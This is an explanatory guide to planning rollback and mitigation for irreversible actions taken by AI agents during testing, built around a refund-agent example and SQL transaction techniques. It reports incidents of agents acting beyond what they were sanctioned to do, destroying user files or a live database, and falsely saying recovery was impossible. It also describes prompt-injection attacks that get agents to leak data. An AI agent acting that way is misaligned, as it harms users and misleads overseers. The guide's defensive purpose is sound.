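# Rollback and mitigation planning for irreversible actions taken by AI agents during testing

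## Agent actions, external effects and the limits of undo

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by using software tools over many steps. It calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next step, often with no person involved until the end. An agent under test can delete records, send email, move money and publish files, and some of the effects remain after the test ends. Rollback and mitigation planning means setting up the test so that its operators can undo most of the agent's actions, and deciding beforehand what they will do about the rest.

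In July 2026, agents under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their own testing incidents that year.

Few ready-made rollback mechanisms exist for agents. Of the 435 works coded in *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, only 27 offer any rollback mechanism. NIST, the US standards agency, was still asking companies and researchers in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) how far "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" of unwanted agent actions had come into practical use.

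### The parts of an agent test

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add software called scaffolding, which finds requests in the model's output, carries them out and adds the results to the model's next input. These requests, such as to run a query, save a file or send a message, are called tool calls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers as typical tools, and customer service as one job developers have built agents to do.

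A test run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Testers usually run each task several times, because the same model behaves differently from one attempt to the next. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which will pass three runs in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). A company that wants to know whether customers can rely on its agent therefore has to repeat the tasks, and the agent performs the actions again each time.

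The test environment is the set of machines, data and services to which the testers mean to confine the agent. A copy of a database on the testers' own server belongs to it, and a customer's inbox does not. When a tool call changes something beyond the environment, that change is an external effect, and restoring the environment leaves it exactly where it is. (NIST's phrase "external state" is wider. It covers any lasting change outside the agent system itself, so it would include the database copy.)

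Testing an agent with tools that have real effects lets testers check what it did, which can differ from what it reports. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent finishes with the words "Your flight has been booked", and the tester checks the database for a reservation rather than relying on that statement. Agents also build on their own earlier steps, so a mistake in step two can spread through steps three to ten. Tools that only read, or that answer "done" and change nothing, would be simpler, but they would hide how the mistake spreads.

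Testers need a way to reset the environment even when nothing goes wrong, because harmless leftovers from one run can distort the measurements in the next. Anthropic advises starting each run from a clean environment. In its internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the git history, a log of file changes, from previous runs.

### A test with 40 refund requests

The running example is a small online shop that wants to know whether a support agent can handle refunds. Its testers write 40 refund requests, which is within the 20 to 50 tasks Anthropic suggests for a first set of tests. The agent has tools to update the orders database, edit files in a shared folder, email customers and call a payment service, an outside company that moves money to and from customers' cards.

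In a hypothetical test, an agent handles a refund for a customer whose kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order and reads the refund policy in the shared folder. It uses the payment service to return $40, marks the order as refunded, adds a line to the refund log in the folder, and emails the customer that the money is on its way. The testers then check whether the order's status changed and whether the right amount went to the right card. Anthropic's sketch of a refund test also requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and keep the refund under a fixed limit.

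That run contains four changes: a payment, a database update, a file edit and an email. Forty such requests produce 160 changes, and running them three times produces 480, including 120 payments and 120 emails. If the testers had copied real customers' details into the requests and left the payment service and mail server live, the tests would send three refunds to a customer who had asked for one.

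Suppose that on request 17 the agent mixes up two customers. It refunds the wrong order, logs the refund, and sends the wrong person an email containing the other customer's name and address. The testers notice ten minutes later. They can restore the database and the folder to their earlier state, but doing so won't recall the email or return the money.

### Internal state and world state

Testers can always rewind an agent's internal state to an earlier point, because all of it is data. It consists of the agent's context (the text of the task so far, including tool calls and results) and any notes it keeps in memory. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) distinguish this internal state from the state of the world, which people can roll back only in part, depending on what the agent did. They point out that a better planner "cannot unsend an email that has already been delivered".

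They conclude that how hard an action is to undo depends on the action itself, so a more capable model or a better prompt doesn't help once the agent has acted. Changing the tools or the workflow does help, for instance by adding a way to cancel or moving irreversible steps to the end. This is fairly good news for someone planning a test, since the testers choose the tools.

Rolling back an agent without reversing its effects on the outside world can make matters worse. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting mismatch. If testers restore an agent at 10:20 from a copy saved at 10:00, the agent returns to its 10:00 state while the outside world stays as it is at 10:20. Agent software varies in how much it saves. Some products save the conversation and task progress, others save the project files, and a few save the whole machine with its running programs, though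 even that copy excludes external records such as a customer's bank account.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and the bank completes the transfer. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, which returns a garbled reply that crashes the agent. The software automatically restores the agent to a point before the transfer, so its context holds no trace of the payment. It pays again under a new reference number, the bank treats this as a new transaction, and Bob receives $1,000 in total. When Zheng and colleagues tested this kind of restart with a simulated bank, all ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, compared with none of the ten runs without one. Ten trials on one setup are little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use,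 but they show that the restore caused the second payment.

An agent's internal state can also stop matching the world even when nothing has been rolled back. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes two accidents from July 2025. In one, Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, failed to create a folder but carried on as though it had succeeded. It then "moved" the user's files one after another into the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. In the other, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a user's live database and told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered his data.

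So the agent is unreliable both in reporting what it has changed and in judging what its operators can still recover. Vanlightly doubts that such an agent should attempt the repair at all. For request 17, the testers would do better to check the payment service's records than to ask the agent whom it paid.

### The output commit problem

Computer scientists met this difficulty long before language models, in systems made of many cooperating programs. Such a system saves its state from time to time so that it can restart after a crash. The programs can all return to a saved point together, but a printer or cash machine cannot take back what it has already printed or dispensed. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues write in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* that the outside world "cannot be relied on to roll back". They conclude that before a system sends anything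 out, it must make sure that it will be able to recover the state from which it sent it, whatever fails later. The problem of meeting this requirement is called the output commit problem.

If the software saves its state just before each payment, then after a crash it has a record that it was about to pay, but it cannot tell from that record alone whether the money went. If it saves just after each payment, a crash between the payment and the save returns it to a point where the payment has not yet been made, and it pays twice, much as in Bob's case. Careful systems hold the output back until they have saved enough to recover, and accept the delay.

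That remedy suits someone whose computer has crashed. A tester's problem is usually that the agent did the wrong thing without crashing, such as refunding the wrong person. Perfect records won't recover the $40, though they will make the shop's books agree with the bank's.

The older work is still useful to testers for its idea of a commit, the moment a change becomes permanent or visible to others. *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager*, by Gray, McJones and colleagues, described in 1981 how an early IBM database handled commits. Before the commit, a program could abandon a group of changes and the database would remove them all. After it, the only remedy for an instruction such as "open the cash drawer" was a further action to compensate for it. Most methods for making a test reversible either delay the commit so that somebody has time to look, or keep whatever the agent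 commits inside the test environment.

### Rollback, compensation and irreversible actions

Rollback means returning a system to a recorded earlier state. The undo button in a word processor does this, and it depends on a journal of changes. The database researcher Jim Gray explained in an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that the program records every change in this journal along with the old values, so it can step backwards through them.

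Compensation is a further action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) gives the example of an employer who underpays someone and corrects the error with a second payment, leaving both payments on record. For centuries before computers, accountants corrected a wrong entry by adding another and never altered the books. A shop also compensates when it refunds a mistaken charge.

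An action is irreversible if neither rollback nor compensation can adequately repair its consequences. If a stranger reads your private letter, you can get the letter back and an apology, but the stranger still knows what was in it.

Gray used a separate term, "real" actions, for those that a system cannot undo, such as paying out cash. This category is broader than irreversible actions as defined here, because compensation can often adequately correct the effects of a real action. For example, a bank that pays out $20 too much can usually debit the customer's account.

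How much repair is adequate is a matter of judgement, and agent researchers disagree about it. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as an action that allows compensation, since the sender can follow it with a correction. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agent actions into five classes by how recoverable they are, and puts any intended delivery to outsiders in the least recoverable class, even if the sender can delete the stored message. The content of the email seems to matter more than either rule allows. A second email can correct the error if the agent tells a customer to expect $40 instead of $30, but it can't undo what happened on request 17, when the agent disclosed one customer's address to another.

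Whether an action can be undone depends as much on preparation as on the action itself. A deleted file is easy to restore if someone saved a copy an hour earlier, but impossible to restore if it was the only copy. When a tester calls a deletion irreversible, the reason may be that nobody made a backup.

### The order of the work

Planning goes in five steps, and each one leaves less for the next to deal with. For the shop they look like this:

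1. List the actions. The testers write down everything that the agent's tools could change, including changes that no refund request calls for, and note how far they could undo each one.
2. Make each action reversible or harmless. The agent works on a copy of the orders database and a saved copy of the folder, its email goes to a server that delivers nothing, and its refunds go to the payment company's test service, where no money moves.
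3. Delay or compensate for whatever must stay live. If the shop insists on using the real payment service, a person approves each refund before it goes out, or the testers agree in advance how they will recover a wrong one.
4. Check before starting. The testers restore the database once to prove that they can, and confirm with a trial message that no email reaches a customer.
5. Respond if something gets out. They stop the run, establish from outside records what left the test environment, contact the people it reached, and repair what they can.

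## Listing the agent's actions and sorting them by how far they can be undone

A list of what an agent could change starts with its tools. The shop's refund agent has four tools, but each usually includes several operations. A payment service that issues refunds can normally charge cards too, and an agent that has mixed up two customers might call either function. The testers should list every operation separately.

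Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting language models to other software. When the agent's software sends a `tools/list` request, the program that offers the tools, called a server, returns a list of them. Each entry gives the tool's name, usually a description, and the arguments the agent fills in, such as an amount or an address. The MCP specification allows the list to change over time and to depend on the login sent with the request. Testers should therefore fetch it with the agent's own login rather than an administrator's, and fetch it again just before the run. They should also note which server each tool belongs to, since two servers may offer tools with the same name, such as `search`.

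The request doesn't return tools built into the agent's own software, such as a command line, so testers have to add those by hand. A command line won't fit on one row of the list, because the agent can use it to run any command, including ones that read a file, delete a folder or upload the customer list to a website. If the refund test doesn't need the command line, removing it is easier than classifying it.

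A tool's arguments matter as much as its name in deciding how to classify it. While Waghmare and Sufi were classifying browser tools, an AI assistant suggested that `browser_find`, which searches a web page, changes nothing. The assistant had missed an optional argument that saves the results to a file.

### The tools' own safety hints

MCP tools can carry four safety hints that might make it quicker to sort an agent's actions. The hints state whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether the agent can safely repeat a call with the same arguments, and whether the tool reaches outside parties. Each missing hint defaults to the most cautious value, so a tool with no hints is treated as one that makes destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside parties.

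The Model Context Protocol project (2026) warns in a blog post that a server's hints can be false. A server can describe a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files, so the specification requires the agent's software to distrust hints unless it has a separate reason to trust the server. Many servers provide no hints, and client software varies in how strictly it applies the cautious defaults. The project recommends network controls or sandboxing for anything that needs a guarantee.

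A hint also describes only one tool, while the danger often comes from a combination of tools. A tool that searches a mailbox does no damage alone. But if the agent also has a tool that can send data out, an attacker who plants instructions in an incoming email may get the agent to find and forward private messages.

Even when accurate, the four hints omit what a test planner most needs: how to reverse a call, who has the power to do it, and what it would cost.

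### Five classes, from no effect to irreversible

Waghmare and Sufi designed their Reversibility Classes to record that information. Each call gets one of five labels, and each label has a suggested rule for how much the agent may do alone.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Someone can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
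| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort; changes to access, credentials, availability or physical objects also belong here | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | The call discloses something, destroys it for good, or has another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone |

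A person can still approve an R4 call. The label only rules out the agent making it unsupervised.

The scheme classifies each call by its worst effect, assuming the tool does what the agent asked. It leaves out tool malfunctions but covers request 17, where the payment service correctly carried out a refund that the agent should never have requested.

Any call that the classifier doesn't recognise counts as R4 unless a trusted server's hints supply a lower class. This is a sensible default for a test because the agent may well find an operation that nobody listed. The drawback is that a person has to approve every harmless call that the testers forgot to list.

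R1 is the most demanding label to justify. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

- A version history, or a copy made before the call, holds the earlier state in full.
- The person or account responsible can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log can meet the requirement for a full record and still leave testers unable to undo the agent's changes, if it shows the old values but provides no way to restore them.

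### Why the same tool can have several classes

A tool's class depends partly on its arguments. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, each tool starts with the class of the broadest thing it can do, and written rules lower the class for specific narrower uses. If an argument is missing or matches no rule, the tool keeps its starting class. The shop's email tool starts at R4, and a rule could lower it for messages to the testers' own mailbox.

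Rules that pass actions as harmless should describe a specific harmless form. Passing every action that contains no alarming words fails even in simple cases, because a database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading, can still call a function that changes data.

An action's rating also depends on who has the authority to undo it. If the agent deletes an order that is in last night's backup, the deletion may be R1 for a tester who can restore the backup herself. If she has to ask the hosting company to restore it, the same deletion is R3, and the order stays deleted until someone there responds.

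The condition about outside observers is the hardest to satisfy. The scheme lets a team lower an action's class for its own set-up if it documents the reason, but never if the action still discloses information. To claim R1 on the basis of backups, a team must declare what it will save, how it will restore it and how long it will keep it. It must also confirm before the call that the copy exists, and if the copy fails, the call returns to its original class. A saved copy of a private file does not justify lowering the class of a payment, or of any automatic process that editing the file sets off.

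The classifier checks that somebody has declared and confirmed a backup, but it doesn't make the backup or test restoring it. In Waghmare and Sufi's trials, some standard undo steps left traces in a database or failed to restore the full state of a project's files.

### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They labelled 333 of them R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4, so they classed more than half of the 203 tools that change anything as irreversible. These are draft labels written with AI help, and they don't measure how often deployed agents do lasting damage.

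One of the two, Sufi, then reviewed 150 of the tools. He rated 148 and left two payment tools unrated for lack of information. His ratings matched the draft in 75 cases, were higher in 67 and lower in six. This is weak evidence for or against the draft's accuracy, because Sufi is a co-author and made 139 of the ratings by approving an AI's proposals in batches. The sample also over-represents the contested middle of the scale, because it included every R1 and R2 tool in the registry.

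He kept most of the draft labels at the ends of the scale, including 28 of 34 at R0 and 30 of 34 at R4. He kept only one of the 31 draft R1 labels, moving fifteen tools to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The differences came partly from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it, so "we can just restore it" is the claim on a tester's list that most needs rechecking.

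Waghmare and Sufi compared the draft labels with MCP's own hints for 481 tools, leaving out the other 55 because they couldn't verify comparable hints for them. They translated the hints into classes by a fixed rule. A read-only tool became R0. Any other tool became R4 if it reached outside parties, R3 if it stayed inside but was destructive, and R1 otherwise. The result differed from the draft label for 118 tools, about a quarter. Some of these differences were inevitable, since no combination of hints produces R2.

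For 61 tools, the difference would have changed whether a person had to approve the call. Using the hints would have required approval for 41 tools that didn't need it under the draft labels, and removed the requirement for 20 that did. Fourteen of those 20 had a draft label of R4. Without an independent check of the labels, nobody can say how many of the 61 differences are errors in the hints and how many are errors in the registry. A planner who relied on hints alone would still be wise to check the tools marked read-only closely.

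### A replay of recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether a gate built on the classes would stop the right calls. They used 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on two public agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ²-bench. In 949 of the runs, the agent read material containing instructions planted by a simulated attacker. The other 1,209 were benign. For each recorded call, they worked out whether a given policy would have required a pause to ask a person.

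Their policy included a session guard. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. They compared their policy with a plain read/write rule, which requires confirmation before any call that changes something.

The attacker achieved their goal in 47 runs, and in 29 of these Waghmare and Sufi could tie the success to a particular call. The guard would have paused all 29 of those calls, while the read/write rule would have paused 18. In the benign runs, the guard would have paused 1,904 times and the read/write rule 1,895 times.

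The guard covered eleven more attacks with nine more interruptions, but all eleven depend on how web visits are classified. A web visit can leak private data because the address that the agent requests can itself carry that data to whoever runs the site. The guard treated web visits as a possible leak, with no approved destinations. When Waghmare and Sufi counted them as ordinary reading instead, coverage fell back to 18 of 29 attacks. The eleven attacks all came from one group of tasks, set in a simulated Slack workplace chat.

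The 29 out of 29 result is also not a prevention rate. It leaves out the 18 successful attacks that the researchers couldn't tie to a call, and nobody reran the agents to see what they would do after a refusal. The replay does support the narrower claim that "only reads" is an unsafe label for a tool that can fetch any web address.

It also gives a rough idea of how much approval work a cautious policy creates. Under the guard, only 119 of the 770 benign runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a pause. In the retail tasks, which are the closest to the shop's, both policies would have paused 776 times in 456 runs, or about 1.7 times per run. At that rate, the shop's 120 runs would need about 204 approvals, which is a good reason to make actions harmless before deciding who will approve them.

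### Searching for a way back before each call

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed label with a search. For each tool, a human curator first records which tool exactly reverses it, which one compensates for it and at what loss, and whether it uses something up or reaches an outside party. Before each call that would change something, the software looks for a sequence of further calls that would undo the change, and refuses the call if it can't find a good enough one.

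Each step in that sequence gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact reversal scores *w*, the curator's confidence in it. A compensating step scores *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss represents a fee or other residue. Any step that permanently uses up a resource or reaches an outside party scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80. For example, if a curator gave a cancellation a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, it would score 0.855 and pass. With a loss of 0.2, it would score 0.76, and POLAR would block the call.

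Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service with six models, attempting 150 runs for each combination of model and task type. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models got worse on retail tasks, with gpt-oss-120B falling from 0.455 to 0.213. On those tasks, POLAR most often blocked calls to return or exchange delivered goods, which a customer may legitimately want to do.

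The airline score also rose when POLAR refused almost every change, which happened when the researchers allowed only exact reversals. The airline tools have none. The gain was 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of trials. A weak agent that often makes the wrong change may do better when it can't make any. Kang and colleagues accept that their results don't show a benefit beyond blanket refusal, and that a task score doesn't measure harm prevented.

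POLAR is therefore a poor fit for the refund test as a gate, because it could well refuse the very action that the testers want to observe. Its instructions to curators are more useful. They amount to a short series of questions to put to each operation:

1. Does another tool exactly undo it?
2. Does it undo itself under some condition?
3. Does reversing it leave a cost that you can name?
4. Does it use up something that nobody can replace?
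5. Does it deliver anything to an outsider?

Answering these questions carefully can change a call's label. Cancelling a flight and booking it again looks like an exact reversal, but the new booking has a new reservation number, so Kang and colleagues count it as compensation. The question about outsiders is worth answering even after finding a way to undo the call, because if a curator records the undo but forgets the outside effect, POLAR can approve a call it should have blocked.

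### Measuring a whole set of tools

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes, in a scheme meant for agents whose users change their minds halfway through a task. Idempotent actions change nothing. (MCP uses "idempotent" differently, for a call that is safe to repeat.) The other classes are reversible, compensable and irreversible, and an action counts as irreversible if its only remedy is prohibitively expensive. The scheme is coarser than R0 to R4 because it has no class for recovery that depends on somebody else's help.

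It adds a single number for a whole task, the reversibility ratio, which is the share of available tools that are either idempotent or reversible. Suppose the refund agent has six tools, for looking up an order, reading a file, updating an order, editing a file, sending an email and issuing a refund. A sent email and a settled payment are neither idempotent nor reversible, so the ratio is 4/6, or about 0.67. If the testers replace live email and payments with test versions that they can reset, the ratio rises to 1.

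In simulated planning, travel and publishing tasks, a lower ratio made changes of plan harder to absorb. With the model DeepSeek-V3, the researchers' own recovery method produced work that averaged 3.70 out of 5 when the ratio was 1, and 2.92 when it was 0.25. Scores for restarting the whole task fell further, from 3.93 to 2.67. The researchers had assigned every simulated tool its class in advance, so the experiment doesn't test whether people can classify real tools correctly.

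The ratio counts tools rather than calls, which limits its use in planning. Zhai and colleagues infer from it that a run of *n* steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ratio) × *n* actions that are difficult or impossible to undo. That holds only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. An agent that checks the order ten times before each refund will take far fewer such actions, and one that gets stuck sending emails will take far more. The ratio is useful for comparing two set-ups of the same test, but it can't replace the list of the agent's actions.

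### The refund test, classified

The table applies Waghmare and Sufi's classes to the shop with everything live. It assumes the testers saved complete copies of the database and the folder beforehand and can restore both themselves. The last four rows list operations that the tools may allow but no refund request needs.

| Operation | Class | Could two careful reviewers disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | R0 | No |
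| Read the refund policy | R0 | No |
| Verify the customer's identity | R0 | Yes. Comparing details with the order changes nothing, but texting the customer a code delivers a message to an outsider (R4) |
| Mark the order as refunded | R1 | Yes. If customers can see the status on the shop's website, an outsider may already have seen it |
| Add a line to the refund log | R1 | No, if only staff can open the folder |
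| Refund $40 to a card | R3 | Yes. It could be R2 if the payment company allows cancellation for a set time, while Zhai and colleagues treat a settled payment as irreversible |
| Email the customer | R4 | Yes. Zhai and colleagues would accept a correction as compensation |
| Charge a card | R2 | Yes. A refund returns the money at a known cost, but it may not repair the damage if the charge left the customer overdrawn |
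| Delete an order | R1 | Yes. A courier may have missed a delivery before the testers restored the record |
| Overwrite the refund policy | R1 | No, if the testers restore it before anyone relies on it |
| Email the order list to an outside address | R4 | No |

Reviewers could reasonably disagree on six of the eleven rows. Charges and refunds fall into different categories because the shop can reverse a mistaken charge by itself, but needs the help of the customer or the payment company to recover a mistaken refund.

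Most of the disagreements are about whether somebody outside the shop has noticed or acted on the change. Reviewers could also disagree about this in the payment row, because a payment company may automatically email a receipt when it issues a refund. Under Waghmare and Sufi's convention, such an incidental notice doesn't raise the class, but a reviewer who counts it as a disclosure would choose R4. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

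When reviewers can't agree on an action's class, the testers should use the higher one and write down the assumption that would justify the lower one, such as "customers can't see the order status". Someone can then check that assumption before the run, and the testers can often make it true. For example, if the agent works on a copy of the database that no website or warehouse reads, reviewers no longer have a reason to disagree about the order status or the missed delivery.

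## Making database changes reversible

Several operations in the refund test count as restorable only if the testers can put the orders database back as it was. A transaction lets them undo changes only until it commits, and an agent's changes often commit sooner than the testers expect. Testers who can't rely on transactions need a copy of the database, a branch or a backup.

### A transaction, step by step

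A transaction is a group of database changes that take effect together or not at all. Suppose the agent works through all 40 refund requests in one session, marks 40 orders as refunded, and gets three of them wrong. In SQL, the language most databases use, the session could look like this:

```sql
BEGIN;

UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded'
WHERE order_id BETWEEN 1001 AND 1037;   -- 37 rows, all correct

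SAVEPOINT first_37;

UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded'
WHERE order_id IN (2001, 2002, 2003);   -- 3 rows, the wrong orders

ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT first_37;         -- undoes the 3, keeps the 37
COMMIT;                                 -- makes the 37 permanent
```

`BEGIN` opens the transaction. Until it ends, queries on the agent's connection return the new statuses, while queries on other connections normally still return the old ones. `SAVEPOINT` marks a point the transaction can return to. After the second update, the testers compare the changed rows with the orders they expected and find the three errors. `ROLLBACK TO SAVEPOINT` undoes everything after that point, and `COMMIT` makes the other 37 changes permanent. A plain `ROLLBACK` in place of the last two lines would undo all 40, which is what testers usually want at the end of a run.

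Rolling back to a savepoint undoes every change made after it, including the correct ones. The example is simple because the three errors came last. If they had been on requests 9, 17 and 31, rolling back to a savepoint just before request 9 would undo 32 changes, 29 of them correct. To undo single refunds, the testers need to set a savepoint before each refund and check the result immediately afterwards.

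### Updates that commit before anyone can undo them

None of this works unless something sends `BEGIN`. Otherwise many databases, including MySQL by default, run in autocommit mode, where each statement is its own transaction and commits as soon as it finishes.

An agent usually reaches the database through a tool, so the tool's code determines when changes commit. In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi tested this on SQLite, a small database that keeps everything in one file, using unmodified tools from public MCP servers. The tool for changing data, `write_query`, committed each update before it returned a result. When the researchers then sent `ROLLBACK`, no transaction was open, so there was nothing to undo.

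The experiment covered only two updates and was repeated once. That is enough here because the result depends on how the tool was written, not on chance. SQLite itself supports transactions. Testers can check their own tool in a minute by using it to change a row in a throwaway database, sending `ROLLBACK`, and checking whether the row reverted.

Once a change has committed, the testers can still reverse it if they saved the old value. Waghmare and Sufi did this with an update that applies only if the row still holds what the agent wrote. For one of the shop's wrong refunds, it would be:

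```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'paid'
WHERE order_id = 2001 AND status = 'refunded';
```

This update restored the row in every trial in which nobody had changed it since, even if somebody had changed a different row. When somebody had changed the same row, the update matched no rows and left the newer value in place. A person then has to decide which value is right, which is better than silently overwriting a colleague's correction.

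Undoing the creation of a table did not always restore the database exactly. SQLite can number new rows automatically with an option called `AUTOINCREMENT`, and it keeps the last number used in an internal table named `sqlite_sequence`. When Waghmare and Sufi created a table with this option and then dropped it, the empty internal table remained. Dropping a table created without the option left nothing behind. The leftover table is harmless in itself, but an automatic check that compares the database with its original state will report a difference. Because of this leftover, they rate creating a table as compensable (R2) rather than restorable (R1).

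### Wrapping a test in a transaction that never commits

Programmers have long used transactions to clean up after ordinary software tests. The test framework opens a transaction, runs the test inside it, and rolls it back at the end whatever the result. *Testing tools*, part of the manual for the Python web framework Django, describes this as the usual arrangement for tests that use a database. Spring, a Java framework, also rolls back test transactions by default.

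The transaction method is attractive because it is faster than the older method, which emptied every table after each test and reloaded the starting data. When a developer proposed it for Django, the time to run the framework's own tests on a laptop fell from 4,285 seconds to 359 with the PostgreSQL database, and from 415 to 79 with SQLite.

Opening a transaction before an agent's run and rolling it back afterwards can also work if the run is short and uses one connection. This approach causes several problems in longer runs and more realistic set-ups.

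A transaction covers only changes made through one connection, and an agent may make changes through another. If the agent starts its own database client from a command line, the client opens a new connection and commits independently. Spring's *Transaction Management* describes an easily missed version of this problem. Some test frameworks enforce a time limit by running the test in a new thread (a separate line of execution within the program), but Spring ties the transaction to the original thread. The test's changes therefore commit, and Spring rolls back an empty transaction. This matters for agent tests, which are likely to have time limits because agents get stuck.

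The same thing can happen when the application runs as a real server. rieckpil's *Spring Boot Testing Pitfall Transaction Rollback in Tests* contrasts tests that run in the same thread as the application, where rollback is automatic, with tests that send requests to a running server from a separate thread. Django's live-server tests empty the tables instead of rolling back. Rollback isn't automatic for an agent that clicks through the shop's website either, because the website's own code opens and commits the transactions.

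A wrapped test never commits, so it also skips any step that the application runs only after a commit. Web applications often delay a step, such as sending a confirmation email, until the database has saved the change. Kraken Tech's *Testing after commit callbacks* demonstrates this with a Django function that should produce the letters A, B, C and D. Inside a wrapped test it produces only A, B and D, because C comes from a step scheduled for after the commit. In the shop's case, the testers would see no confirmation email and might conclude that the agent's refund doesn't trigger one. Django has a helper that runs these postponed steps anyway. Testers need to make sure live email can't go out before they use it, because it will run any step that emails a customer.

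A transaction also locks each row it changes, so nobody else can change that row until the transaction ends. In ordinary software the lock lasts milliseconds. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that agents may run for hours or days, and that the model spends most of that time producing text while the locks stay in place. They ran several agents at once on ten tasks in which the agents needed the same data, using a strict scheme that locks whatever an agent reads or changes. The agents deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per trial, each waiting for a lock that another held. Running them in parallel was only 1.04 times as fast as running them one after another.

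They also tried the other standard scheme, which lets all agents proceed and checks for conflicts when they commit. If it finds a conflict, it discards the whole run. This scheme ran at 0.93 times the speed of agents working one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

These tasks were chosen to cause conflicts, and common databases don't usually make readers wait for a changed row, so 40 refunds on 40 different orders would fare better. But a single forgotten transaction can still block other sessions and slow the system, which is why *DiagDBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that repair databases, uses a long-lived PostgreSQL transaction as one of the faults to diagnose. An open transaction can also prevent the database from removing old versions of rows, which makes its files grow.

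Finally, an agent that can send arbitrary SQL can end the testers' transaction itself by sending `COMMIT`. On MySQL, it can also do this by accident. Transactions there cannot nest, so if the agent opens its own with `START TRANSACTION`, MySQL commits the one the testers had opened.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Even a rollback that works as designed doesn't restore everything.

Databases usually number orders and refunds from a counter, which PostgreSQL calls a sequence. According to PostgreSQL's *Sequence Manipulation Functions*, a number taken by a transaction that later aborts is not reused, because other transactions would otherwise have to wait for that one to finish before taking a number. If the testers roll back 40 refunds numbered 501 to 540, the next refund is number 541. The gap is harmless, but a check that requires the second run to start at refund 501 will fail. A rollback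 also doesn't undo a change made to the counter with `setval`.

Numbers used outside the database are more of a problem. If the agent emails refund number 501 to a customer and the server crashes before the commit, the counter may return to its old value and assign 501 to someone else. PostgreSQL's advice is to commit before using the number outside the database.

**Statements that commit by themselves.** In MySQL, many statements commit whatever transaction is open before they run, and usually commit again after. The list includes:

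- `CREATE TABLE`, `ALTER TABLE`, `DROP TABLE` and `TRUNCATE TABLE`, which create, alter, delete and empty tables
- `CREATE USER`, `GRANT` and `REVOKE`, which change who has access
- maintenance commands such as `ANALYZE TABLE` and `OPTIMIZE TABLE`

If an agent marks 40 orders as refunded in a MySQL transaction and then adds a column for the reason, the `ALTER TABLE` commits all 40 updates, and a later `ROLLBACK` removes neither the updates nor the column. Creating a temporary table doesn't commit the transaction, but the table survives a rollback. MariaDB is closely related to MySQL, and its *SQL statements Causing an Implicit Commit* gives a similar rule of thumb that statements changing the structure of the database commit the transaction. PostgreSQL can roll back most structural changes, so testers have to check how the product they use behaves.

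A rollback does not undo calls to outside services. A trigger is a rule stored in the database that runs automatically when a row changes. If the shop has a trigger that tells the warehouse about every refunded order, the message may go out while the transaction is still open. Rolling back the transaction would then restore the row without recalling the message.

A job queue is a list of tasks that an application leaves for background programs. If the queue is stored in the same database, a rollback removes any job added during the transaction, normally before a background program has seen it. A job sent to a separate queueing program stays there and runs despite the rollback.

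Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Environments*, describe how a single request from an agent to a web service can launch background jobs, call outside services, write files and change the database. A database rollback reverses only the database changes. Copying the database doesn't solve this by itself either, because the copy includes the triggers and any live addresses they contain. Before the run, testers should check the triggers and queues and disconnect anything that connects to outside systems.

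### Copies, branches, snapshots and change logs

The alternatives to a transaction all let the agent commit normally. The testers then discard the database the agent worked on or restore it to an earlier state.

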